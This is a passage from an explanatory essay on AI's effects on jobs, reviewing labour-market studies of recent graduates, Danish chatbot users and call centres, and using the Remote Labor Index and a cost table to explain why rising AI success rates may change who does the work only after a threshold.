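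David Autor has given several reasons to expect AI to resemble earlier technologies. He argues that automating some steps of a job makes the others more valuable. In a 2024 paper he added that AI could let people with moderate training do work that now requires an expert, much as nurse practitioners took on some of doctors' work. He also expects low birth rates to leave rich countries short of workers.

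Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale University, bases her case on the pace of change. In October 2025 she and three co-authors measured how much the mix of American occupations had shifted since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and compared that with the shifts at the same stage of earlier technologies. The mix was changing only about one percentage point faster than in the early years of the internet, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT. New technologies have usually taken decades to change what people do at work.

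Autor's reasons are strong as long as some valuable tasks still need people. Past episodes can't show that this will remain true, because every earlier machine was specialised. Gimbel's comparison is good evidence that AI had not yet disrupted the job market unusually fast, but the internet's effects had barely begun at the same stage.

### Evidence on jobs since 2022

The newest evidence comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026), *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, which uses data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied the summer of 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer and because they thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for its effects to show.

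Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not classified as unemployed. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

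Payroll records give a more worrying picture of particular occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows millions of Americans up to June 2026 using data from ADP, a payroll company that handles pay for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). The paper sorts occupations by their exposure to AI and compares employment at different ages.

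They found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. For example, if employment in the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to 89. This gap had been about 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

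The 19% gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff, as it did when German manufacturers bought robots. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% decline after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. The losses were greatest in occupations where people used AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Pay had hardly changed, and leaving out technology companies made little difference to the results.

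Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the revised study itself lists several weaknesses:

- The gap narrows when the researchers account for education.
- Part of the divergence began before generative AI spread.
- The gap is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.
- The results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring.

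Among other studies, the Stanford lab cites one that links AI to higher employment across whole sectors and another, by Tucker, that finds less hiring of young people in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT appeared. After adjustments, some of the trends Tucker found may have started earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Few employers can have reorganised their work around chatbots by then, so something else, such as rising interest rates, probably contributed.

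The payroll gap and the steady unemployment rate are compatible. If 30% of young workers would normally be in highly exposed occupations, a 19% gap would keep about 6% of young workers out of those jobs. If four in five of them found other work, as many young women did when telephone exchanges switched to dial, unemployment would rise by only about one percentage point. A household survey with few recent graduates could miss a rise that small. Neither study shows what the young people missing from exposed occupations in 2026 are earning.

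Among all workers, the effects are harder to find. In June 2026 the Yale Budget Lab found no clear relationship between the use of AI and changes in American employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). An International Labour Organization review that month concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had together cut jobs over three years of solid economic growth, which is unusual outside a recession. AI is one possible cause. Another is that many of these firms had hired heavily just after the pandemic.

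The most precise estimates come from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. For a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, software development and teaching. The study compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. It also compared workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots.

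After two years, chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Some workers also had new tasks, such as teachers who now checked whether pupils had written their own homework. This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weaker evidence about 2026, because the data end before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own.

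### Call centres

Answering customers' questions was among the first jobs that people expected AI to take. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, reports that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline started in rich countries at about the time chatbots spread.

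In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work. After ChatGPT appeared, they stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both, so this comparison strengthens the case that AI played a part.

Few people who leave call centres move into better office jobs. Of those in middle-income countries who move to other jobs, 10.8% go into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many of these jobs consist of tasks that AI can also do, so they may have to move again.

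Employment in the Philippines, one of the largest providers of call centres to foreign companies, seems to contradict this. The country's industry association reported that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million (Straits Times). This may be partly because firms in rich countries moved work there to save money, which would reduce jobs worldwide while adding them in the Philippines. The association's figures also include office services other than answering calls and stop at the end of 2025, while the decline Revelio measured was steepest in the latest quarter.

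AI may still have displaced workers there despite the growth, because hiring might have been faster without it. A 2025 study found that AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. If a whole call centre had the same gain, its clients would have to send it 15% more work to keep the same number of people busy. The industry has also cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. But reaching the old target would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic plan. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad also threaten the industry.

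### From a test to a workplace

AI's ability to do whole pieces of work has improved much faster than employment has changed. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a product or building a game. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

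A score of 41.3% does not mean that clients have given 41.3% of such projects to AI. A client doesn't know beforehand which projects the AI will get right, so somebody has to check every attempt. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and the client pays the freelancer whenever the AI fails. The table shows the average cost per project.

| AI's success rate | If checking costs $60 | If checking costs $300 |
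|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | $905 |
| 41.3% | $432 | $672 |
| 90% | $140 | $380 |

Trying AI before hiring a freelancer starts to save money at a success rate of about 13% if checking the work is cheap, and 53% if checking is expensive. At the October 2025 success rate, it would have cost more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At the November 2026 rate, it saves money on work that is easy to check, such as a logo, but not on work that takes hours to check, as a building plan might. An AI system can therefore improve for years without changing who does the work, and then become worth using within a few months.

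The index also leaves out much of what an employer pays for. Its projects come with written instructions and files, and the agent delivers a finished product. Workers often also have to find out what a client really wants, coordinate with colleagues and take responsibility for mistakes. These tasks may be the weak links that keep a person in the job. Restrepo makes a related distinction between work that AI could do and work that is worth giving to it, since the computing power might be more valuable in other uses.

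Firms also have to change the work around the task, which took AT&T decades. This may take less time with AI, which needs no new wiring or telephones. Chicago Booth Review also reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. But people can use AI before their firms reorganise around it. In the Danish data, chatbots were already common in workplaces where pay and hours had not changed.
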